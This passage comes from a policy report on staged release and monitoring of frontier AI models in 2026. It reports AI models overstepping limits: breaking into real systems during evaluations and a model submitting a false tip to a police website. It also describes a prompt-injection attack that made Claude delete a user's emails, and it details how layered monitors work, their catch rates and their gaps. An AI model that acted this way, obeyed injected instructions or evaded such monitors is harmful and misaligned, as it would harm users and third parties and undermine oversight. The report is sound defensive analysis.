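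The Hugging Face break-in also fits these categories poorly. SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and neither occurred. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation of hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue either way whether the exception applied.

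If a 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the company determines that an incident occurred, a mistaken decision like the one OpenAI's staff made about the 27 June alarm also postpones the legal deadline. A developer can avoid this by counting from the first credible alarm. It should plan for the shortest deadline that might apply and send a brief report that it can correct later.

### The dispute over government review

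Supporters want someone other than the developer to look at a model before many people can use it. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit quoted by California Insider, expected large companies to cut corners, so it asked Congress to make the June review mandatory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner also welcomed it but criticised the administration for belatedly rebuilding what it had dismantled in its first year.

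The test for a pilot earlier in this report also applies to a government review. With a 2% chance of a serious flaw and a loss equal to 1,000 weeks of benefits, a 30-day delay is worthwhile if reviewers would find at least 21% of such flaws. In a 90-day review, they would have to find 64%. If the government tests the model while the developer is still finishing its own tests, the review adds little or no delay and can be worthwhile even if reviewers find a much smaller share of flaws.

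An NSA review might meet that standard for hacking, because the agency knows about attacks and targets that developers do not. It would help much less with the risks from biological weapons or from a model that conceals its actions, because the order's tests cover only cyber capabilities.

The Fable 5 case is poor evidence for either side of this argument. Supporters could say that a test before 9 June would have found the jailbreak before the public had the model, but the order was only a week old when Anthropic released Fable 5, and the framework did not exist yet. The government instead used an emergency power after release, and the effects of that do not show how a planned review would work.

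Critics also doubt that Fable 5 was dangerous enough to justify the directive. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He added that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. The government may have had classified evidence, but it did not show the public any. Restricting access by nationality was also a poor way to address a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well.

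Organisations that could have used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems went without it for two weeks, and users of Fable 5 waited longer. The two-week loss to defenders is small if attackers have no comparable model, because attackers gain nothing in the meantime. But if Stamos was right that other public models presented the same risks, attackers could still use those models while some defenders went without the delayed ones.

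Congresswoman Lori Trahan, who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected to how the government chose who could use GPT-5.6 Sol, describing the procedure as "No law. No process. No oversight." Her complaint is stronger because the review framework is unpublished, and a small company cannot prepare for a review whose conditions only its competitors know. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had seen the framework while open-source developers were mostly left out, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published.

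Some people also suspect the government of favouring some large companies over others. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about military uses of AI, and Anthropic was suing over the designation. Anthropic then received a binding directive, while OpenAI received a request. The reason could simply be that Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI had not. Without published criteria or written reasons, nobody outside the government can check which explanation is right.

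OpenAI complied but, as O'Brien reported, said publicly that this kind of government approval should not become "the long-term default". This is compatible with its support for the June order, because letting a government test a model for 30 days is different from letting it approve each customer. But the order already provides for the government to help select trusted partners, so testing can turn into customer approval unless the framework keeps them separate.

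Publishing the criteria would answer much of the criticism and still keep the review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that the US standards agency NIST publish the qualifications for a trusted partner. The tests could stay classified, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

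An additional assessor would take time and money, as the proposal acknowledges. The government could limit the delay by committing to reply within the 30 days and giving the developer its reasons in writing. If the government found a jailbreak, it could give the developer enough detail to reproduce and fix it. Anthropic says it did not get that detail when the directive arrived on 12 June.

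## Widening access step by step

After its own tests and any government review, a developer must still decide who gets the model first, which functions they receive, how long this limited release lasts and what result permits the next step. In 2026 the leading developers explained in detail who would get access first and to which functions, but said almost nothing about what result would permit the next step.

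### Who enters first, and what they receive

Who should get access first depends on the purpose of the step. A developer needs people whose work resembles that of later customers if the goal is to find faults, and people who can repair important systems if the goal is to give defenders an adaptation buffer. The cyber releases of 2026 mostly served defenders.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic, and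 for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet security requirements before getting access.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, among others. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the two tiers of its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research, including checking whether a flaw can be exploited. One of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

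Daybreak users must verify their identity, accept continuous monitoring and sign binding agreements, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. Since 1 September they have also needed hardware security keys, small devices that make a stolen password useless on its own. Security companies can build the models into their products, but their customers do not automatically get direct access.

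These conditions matter more as a programme grows. If each organisation has a 1% chance of losing control of an account during the step, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 organisations, 87% with 200, and nearly 100% with 650. A developer that admits hundreds of partners should therefore expect somebody to steal an account, and make sure it can detect the theft and cut off access.

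In a cyber release, the first users often receive a more dangerous version than the public gets later. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that Fairwind members used Google's new model with its cyber guardrails removed. Even a year without incidents among them would not show that the public version's guardrails work. That evidence has to come from red-teaming or a separate pilot of the version the public will use.

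When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it said it would launch new cyber safeguards with an upcoming Claude Opus model and refine them there before releasing anything as capable as Mythos Preview to the public. Because the Opus model would be safer, a failure would do less damage. But criminals may not try as hard to get past the safeguards on a weaker model, so the safeguards could still fail on a more capable one, where there is more to gain.

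### How much a clean pilot proves

The earlier formula for catching rare misbehaviour in internal tests also shows how much a clean pilot proves. If a model fails at a rate *r* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record over *n* trials falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*:

**no failures in n trials: r is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence**

One failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*.

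A medical pilot in Utah shows how the rule applies to a planned series of steps. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how an AI system from the company Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions on 5 October without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician's role shrinks as the number of patients grows:

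| Patients | What the physician does | When an error comes to light | Failure rate still possible after a clean step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Before treatment | Up to 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | After the prescription is issued | Up to 0.6% |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Only if the case is in the sample | Depends on the sample |

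After 100 clean cases, a 3% failure rate would still mean 12 wrong prescriptions among the next 400 patients. After 500 clean cases, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 among the next 10,000. Those limits seem reasonable for acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and a later review could correct them, but they would be far too high for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

The figures also depend on the physician noticing every error. If the physician catches only 80% of them, reviewing 100 cases is equivalent to reviewing 80 perfectly, and the limit rises from 3% to 3.75%. The sampling stage is an even weaker check. If the failure rate were 0.6% and the physician checked 20 cases a week, they would find an error about once every eight weeks.

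A chatbot can be tested in many more trials, but it is also used far more after release. A pilot of 50,000 conversations with no failures puts an upper limit of 0.006% on the failure rate. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate at that limit would produce 6,000 failures daily. To lower the limit to ten failures a day, the developer would need 30 million conversations with no failures, and few limited releases could collect that many.

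The developer can instead control how much it widens access at once. If the next step has *g* times as many conversations as the last clean one, the limit on expected failures during that step is 3*g*, whatever the size of the pilot. That limit is six if access doubles and 30 if it increases tenfold. Going directly from 50,000 conversations a day to 100 million is a 2,000-fold increase, which gives the limit of 6,000 failures. The developer could reach the same level in four tenfold steps or 11 doublings. If each step lasted a week, doubling would take seven weeks longer.

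Widening access step by step suits failures that a company can notice and fix after a few cases, but not failures where a single case could be catastrophic.

Conversations are also less independent than they look. If all 50,000 come from 500 people and the failure depends on who is using the model, the pilot has tested closer to 500 cases. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.6%, a hundred times higher than it would be for 50,000 independent conversations. A developer should report the number of distinct users and kinds of task along with the total number of conversations.

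### Why early users may not resemble later ones

The rule assumes that later trials are like earlier ones. Early testers of Gemini 4 Argon included the accounting firm Deloitte, the legal publisher LexisNexis and the drug company Isomorphic Labs (Mullick, 2026, *Google releases Gemini 4 Argon AI model to public*). Such companies have trained staff and legal departments. Later users include subscribers who open the model in a phone app or a search engine. Some are in distress, and some cannot recognise a wrong answer.

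A small difference in the mix of users can hide a common failure. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only to people in a mental health crisis, in one out of every 1,000 of their conversations. If these conversations make up 0.5% of a 50,000-conversation pilot, the pilot includes only 250 of them and has a 78% chance of showing no failures. If they make up 10% of conversations after full release, the model gives dangerous advice 10,000 times a day. This exceeds the earlier limit of 6,000 because that calculation treated pilot users and full-release users as the same.

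More conversations of the same kind help little here. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 conversations from the affected group without a failure. It can recruit people from that group and give them proper support, or simulate their conversations if a live test would be unethical. It should also compare the languages, ages and tasks in the pilot with those it expects later, and keep access narrow for groups it has barely tested.

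People also change how they use a model over time. Once they trust it, they give it longer tasks and stop checking its work. Criminals may ignore a product with a thousand users but attack it when it has a hundred million.

### How long the steps lasted in 2026

The main cyber releases of the year had steps of very different lengths.

| Model | First outside users | Next step | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
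| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, about 50 organisations | 2 June, about 150 more organisations | 56 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, a limited group in Daybreak | 4 September, ChatGPT Business and Pro customers | 1 day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, members of Fairwind | 13 October, developers, businesses and subscribers | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November, selected Daybreak Red customers | All Daybreak Red customers | "Coming weeks" |

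Google prepared the first group of users for Gemini 4 Argon before the model arrived. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) gave a smaller cyber model to governments and trusted partners in a pilot. The company opened Fairwind in early September with another small model, and more than 650 organisations had joined by the end of the month. Thousands of Google employees were also already using Argon. Vetting partners on a less dangerous model saves time later and gives the developer a chance to find weak account security when a breach would do less harm.

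Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google planned to gather feedback from testers before wider release and was still strengthening the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. At the general release, the company reported that outside testers had unlocked less than 1% of the biology tasks they tried. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in material the model was reading succeeded 0.7% of the time on one benchmark. These results are useful, but Google does not appear to have said beforehand which results it would require.

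**GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI had announced that it would open advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of alpha testers and then to users of Daybreak Blue. When the model came out, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that only a limited number of Daybreak customers could use it. OpenAI also promised Daybreak participants $1 billion in credits for model use, training and support. The day after the release, Astra began reaching Business and Pro customers, according to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026).

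A day is too short for defenders to repair much, or for a developer to learn much about ordinary use. The evidence for the wider release therefore came almost entirely from internal use and pre-launch tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the staggered release frustrated users and that Sam Altman apologised, which suggests how much commercial pressure even a short wait can create.

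OpenAI was much slower to widen access to the functions it considered most dangerous. On 5 November, 63 days after launch, it was still extending early Astra access through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and individual security researchers. Deciding on access to these functions separately is sensible because most customers do not need a model that can attack a browser. This approach works only if the public version's safeguards stop customers from using those functions.

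**GPT-6 Cyber**, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, came out the same day. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) gives the model's results on a decoy test like the one OpenAI had used on Astra. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked the decoys in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no attacks when GPT-6 Cyber had the instructions.

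A rate of 0.07% is about one run in 1,400. If OpenAI used the same number of runs with the instructions, the clean result would rule out only rates above about 0.2%. OpenAI therefore had good reason to start with selected Red customers. By default, it accepts API requests only from networks it has approved. When it admitted the first customers to GPT-6 Cyber, it also opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in the tier, so each group moved up one model at a time.

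### Whether defenders used their lead

Project Glasswing offers the best evidence on whether a head start helps. According to Anthropic's 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after about six weeks. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

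Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself:

| Stage | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the reported flaws, some of which they had asked to receive without a prior check. If the unchecked estimates were as accurate as the checked ones, Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 real flaws of this severity, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them.

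Anthropic gave two reasons to expect improvement. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some repair flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. A patch took two weeks on average. Finding flaws had become easy, so how much these projects gained from extra weeks of access to the model depended on how fast people could check and repair the code.

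Anthropic directed most of its funding to the easier part of the work. It committed up to $100 million in model usage credits, compared with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The comparison is slightly unfair, since partners can also use the model to write patches. Even so, a developer planning a similar release should pay for reviewers and maintainers from the first day.

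Companies that own their code can fix it faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product, used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed much of the difference to companies fixing their own software. A defensive release should therefore start with organisations that can both repair a flaw and deliver the update to their users.

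Anthropic ended the partners' exclusive access when it released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Project Glasswing. Some partners had started several weeks before the announcement. But 63 days is less than the 90 usually allowed before a single flaw is disclosed, and maintainers who received reports on 22 May had until about 20 August. After the release, the partners could keep their lead over attackers only if Fable 5's safeguards stopped attackers from using the same abilities.

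On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 a week later. Its work may have been further along than that statement suggested, but outsiders had little time to test the result. The US government issued its directive three days after the release, over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow.

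Rivals also caught up quickly. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. In May, Mythos Preview had been the strongest model on the ExploitBench hacking test. Astra achieved a perfect score on that test and reached paying customers on 4 September, 150 days after the start of Project Glasswing and three months after the forecast. Argon followed in October. A defender who had counted on having six months from June to prepare would have been late. But both models had safeguards and they came from only two companies, so the forecast may still prove right about the wider spread.

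The early partners also still had flaws left to find. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview in the spring, and in November Riley reported that an early research campaign with GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Some of the code may have been new, and the later model was probably better at finding subtle flaws. Each generation of models can therefore require another round of repairs, even for an organisation that made good use of its early access to the previous one.

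Project Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. On 6 October the company moved Glasswing's members into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, so a temporary head start became a permanent arrangement. For the next release of this kind, it would be better to widen access once a set share of reported critical flaws have an installed patch than after a set number of days. A deadline would still be necessary, because one slow maintainer could otherwise delay access for everyone else.

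### A browser agent with a known weakness

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a user's browser. The extension's main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them. In one test, the attacker wrote in an email that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

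Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reported tests with 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. New protections reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, such as form fields that a person cannot see, and the success rate for these fell from 35.7% to 0%.

About one attack in nine (11.2%) still worked. Anthropic at first gave access to only 1,000 Max plan subscribers, and it blocked the agent from some categories of website, including financial services. The agent also had to ask before taking risky actions such as making a purchase or sharing personal data. These limits reduced the number of people an attacker could reach and the damage a successful attack could do.

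The 0% result calls for the same caution as a pilot that found no problems. Zero successes in 50 attacks, for instance, would rule out only success rates above 6%, and attackers can invent a fifth type of attack. Anthropic wanted to test with real users partly because its own testers could not imagine everything people would encounter on the web.

In November 2025 Anthropic extended access to all Max subscribers. By then it had reported an attack success rate of around 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, in a different test, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. The sequence is a good model for other agents because Anthropic published an attack success rate before each expansion and the rate had fallen. It would have been even better if Anthropic had set a target for that rate in August.

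### Cruise's driverless permits

Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors, widened its service in San Francisco with formal permission at each step. It tested with safety drivers, then without them, and later charged for driverless rides at night in part of the city. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded dozens of cases in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews.

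Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 75 days after the vote.

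Cruise later estimated in a recall notice that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out such a rate would have required 30 million to 300 million miles without one. Cruise's driverless cars had covered about 5 million. A longer pilot at the same scale could not have covered enough miles before the vote, but engineers could have tested in simulation what the car would do with a person underneath it.

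The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. It said Cruise had at first shown officials footage of the impact but not of the dragging, though Cruise disputed this. Regulators had been relying on the company's reports to decide whether its cars could stay on the road. Developers should therefore have to hand over complete records of every serious incident to get permission to widen access, and should lose that permission if they do not.

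## Monitoring and escalation once a model is in use

Widening access step by step only works if the developer notices failures and responds quickly. The number of harmful actions that take place before anyone responds is roughly:

**share of actions that are harmful × actions per day × days until someone responds**

Suppose one in a million of a model's actions is harmful, the model takes a million actions a day, and the developer needs ten days to respond. About ten harmful actions will occur before the developer responds. If use grows tenfold, that number will rise to about 100 unless the developer cuts its response time to one day. A team that checks 50 alarms a day during a limited release will also receive about 500 a day after the same expansion, so the developer should hire and train more reviewers before it widens access.

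A pilot without alarms does not prove that the monitoring works, because a broken detector raises no alarms either. The developer has to plant harmful cases and count how many the system catches. OpenAI does this for its most severe category. When Astra came out, that category had been triggered only by mistake or in such tests. The tests have to be large, because a detector that catches nine out of ten planted cases could have a true catch rate as low as 61%, at 95% confidence.

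### Cheap detectors first, people last

Having a capable model check everything another model does is expensive, so developers monitor in layers. A cheap detector checks all activity, a more capable automated reviewer examines whatever the detector flags, and people see only the cases that the reviewer passes on. Suppose the detector uses a share *a* of the computing power that the monitored work uses, and flags a share *e* of that work. If the reviewer needs *b* times the computing power of the work it checks, the total overhead is:

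**a + e·b**

A detector might use 1% as much computing power as the work it monitors and flag 2% of that work for review. If the reviewer uses as much computing power as the work it checks, the two add 3% in total. If each catches 90% of the harmful actions that reach it, together they catch 81%. If the developer used the same 3% to have the reviewer check a random sample, it would catch less than 3% of the harmful actions. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally relied on samples for its evaluations and reviewed them after the fact.

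The system that OpenAI described in August 2026 has a much higher overhead than 3%. OpenAI estimated it at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored model, and said that it varied substantially between workloads. The first layer inspects the model's internal activity for each token, or small unit of text, that the model produces. It passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available written reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

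A 20% compute overhead gives a company a reason to monitor less. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the figure reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. The company did not disclose what share of its total computing power it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out the full cost.

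### OpenAI's 30-minute limits

OpenAI's procedure for its own training runs and evaluations sets two time limits:

1. After the monitoring system detects concerning activity, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
2. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it gives the alert the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams.
3. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

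The last step is the most important because it requires a pause when there is uncertainty. It would probably have required one after the June alarm, before the Hugging Face break-in.

Paging three teams at once also makes it less likely that a real alarm gets lost. If an alarm has to go through three teams in turn, and each passes on 90% of real alarms, 27% are lost. If all three receive it at once and any of them can order a pause, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because each team may assume that another is dealing with the alarm.

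An hour can still pass between detection and pause, and the total delay is longer if the first layer is slow to notice the problem. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in an hour. A pause after an hour comes too late to prevent the deletion of a database, but early enough to interrupt a long attack. Anthropic reported in September that the runs in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

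Monitoring has to happen while the model is working to catch such an attack in time. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, an earlier OpenAI system for monitoring internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended. Reviews were meant to finish within 30 minutes, but for a 34-hour session the first warning would still have come after the damage.

Software has to stop the fastest kinds of harm without waiting for a person. In August Anthropic introduced a classifier that detects when a model under test aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

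### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take 10 million actions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 9 of these and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless actions would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 1,000 | 9,998,990 | 9,999,990 |
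| Total | 1,009 | 9,998,991 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alarms, about 0.9%, are real. Catching the tenth harmful action would raise that share to just 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate by 90% would raise the share to about 8%.

**Staffing.** If the 10 million actions take place in one day and a person needs 15 minutes for each alarm, reviewing the alarms takes about 252 hours a day. That requires 44 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or busy periods. Someone who checks 32 alarms per shift would see a real one about once every three and a half shifts, and could easily get used to dismissing alarms. Anthropic found a related problem when its staff wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

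A second automated layer makes the work manageable. Suppose it dismisses 98% of the false alarms but also one of the nine real ones. Staff then receive 28 alarms, of which 8 are real, and can check them in seven hours. But the system now misses two harmful actions instead of one, so staff should also check a sample of the alarms that the second layer dismissed.

Developers also need to decide how serious a problem must be before a person sees it. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, the monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks at one of the two lowest severity levels. Sending all of those flags to people would produce about 136,000 alerts per million tasks, compared with about 630 at the serious levels. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's earlier monitoring of coding agents sent people about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, from tens of millions of sessions. A small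 team can properly investigate that many, which is about seven a day.

**Automatic stops.** If the first detector stopped every task it flagged, it would interrupt 1,000 harmless tasks to stop 9 harmful ones, or about 111 for each harmful one. This is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than 111 times as much damage as an unnecessary pause. Losing a customer's database easily does that much damage compared with a pause of a few minutes, but may not if thousands of customers have to wait a day for someone to release their work.

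A permanent ban harms an innocent user much more than a paused task does, so it needs stronger evidence. After the second layer, there are still 2.5 false alarms for each real one, so a developer that banned every flagged user at that point would mostly ban innocent people. It makes sense to pause tasks automatically on weak evidence and leave permanent decisions to people.

### What happens to a customer's paused task

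When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it extended its internal monitoring to customers who let the model use tools. The system compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request to find signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes that nobody requested.

Monitoring runs while the agent works. If the system detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, users may then see an explanation and the agent's actions, and decide whether it is safe to continue. Monitoring stays on if they do. In the API, a stopped task ends and the user has to start again. Because of OpenAI's privacy commitments, some users do not get a detailed explanation.

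Letting users decide leaves OpenAI's staff with fewer cases to review, and users often know best whether they wanted a file deleted. But their judgment is poor when the action affects somebody else. A user in a hurry might approve an agent's use of a colleague's password. A developer should let users approve risks to their own work but send cases that affect other people to its staff. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

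OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor can miss misbehaviour or intervene only after harm has occurred. In some uses of the API, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the work automatically. OpenAI also expects it to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

A separate system monitors for misuse by the customer. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and passes relevant material to a model trained to apply OpenAI's safety rules. That model can block the answer. In higher-risk uses, another detector can briefly hold back the text while a second check assesses whether it is harmful. A false alarm there delays a harmless answer only until the second check finishes, so OpenAI can make that detector very sensitive.

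### Who may stop what

An escalation ladder settles in advance who may take each measure, so that staff do not have to look for a manager at night. A developer could arrange it like this:

| Measure | Who may order it | When | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a task | The monitoring system, or anyone on call | At once | The user and the team on call |
| Suspend an account | A trained reviewer | Within hours, with a temporary block if the danger is immediate | The account holder, with a way to appeal |
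| Restrict a function for all users | The safety or security manager on duty | Within an hour of confirming a serious flaw | Affected customers, product managers and external assessors |
| Withdraw a model | A named executive, or a deputy who is always reachable | Within hours, after restricting the dangerous function | The board, all customers and the relevant authorities |

The higher measures affect more people, so they require more authority. But a person who cannot reach the next level should be able to take a temporary measure alone, so that a dangerous function doesn't run all night because someone missed a call. For example, if the manager on duty does not answer within 15 minutes, the reviewer could disable the function until somebody answers.

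Restarting a model should require more authority than stopping it. The person who approves a restart should not be responsible for meeting the project's deadline, and should record what caused the alarm and why it is safe to continue. Since most alarms are false, staff also need a promise that nobody will punish them for a reasonable pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

OpenAI has several options between a warning and a ban. It can monitor an account more closely, apply stricter filters, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or remove access to the most advanced biology and cyber functions. On the API, a business can attach an identifier to each of its own users, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole business.

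The escalation plan also has to include notifying people outside the company who may have been harmed. They are often the only ones who can limit the damage, for example by changing a stolen password. The developer should contact them as soon as it has confirmed what happened, even if it does not yet know why, and should prepare any legally required report at the same time.

### The false police tip

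On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for public tips. The model submitted a false tip, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" in the area. Anthropic noted that the website did not contain a description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

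Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reported that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police had not known about the tip until then. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

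The tip probably did little damage, but only because of the website's spam filter. If it had reached a detective, the police could have spent two months following a false lead. If Anthropic had received an alert on the day of the test, it could have asked the police to delete the tip the next morning. The nine-day wait to notify the police after the discovery is also hard to justify, since they could have acted on a short message without waiting for a full investigation.

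Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or sign in to an account, type in personal details or make destructive submissions. It had not forbidden sending off forms in general. A monitor that only checks whether a model follows its instructions can miss whatever those instructions leave out. For tests on live websites, it would have helped to hold every submission to an outside organisation until a person approved it.

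Anthropic has suspended live internet access for internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This rightly puts monitoring before exposure, but Anthropic should specify what detection rate counts as reliable. For instance, if the monitor caught all of 60 varied, planted submissions, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than about 5% of similar ones.

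### Other failures of detection

Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three break-ins it disclosed in July. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. New monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5. These results support using several kinds of monitor, but known incidents are easier to catch than new ones. METR later raised doubts about Anthropic's monitoring.

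Some failures happen because a safeguard is not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing on platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that this gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely, and raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

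A tip from outside the company alerted Anthropic to another failure on the same platforms in April 2026. Developers should therefore give the public an easy way to report problems, and should route those reports to the on-call staff who receive automated alarms.

Developers can find many monitoring gaps themselves by comparing two lists. The first uses computing and billing records to list every system that runs the model, including evaluations, contractors' tools and outside test environments. The second lists every system that sends records to the monitors. Any system that appears only on the first list is unmonitored, and developers should connect it to the monitors or switch it off before giving more people access to the model.

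## Rollback, withdrawal and shutdown

A developer that has listed every system running its model knows what it would have to switch off in an emergency. Stopping a model is the last control a developer uses, after tests, limited access and monitoring have failed to prevent a problem. But the developer has to build the means to stop the model before the other controls, because they depend on it. The developer can keep a release limited only if it can revoke access, and monitoring helps only if someone can act on an alarm.

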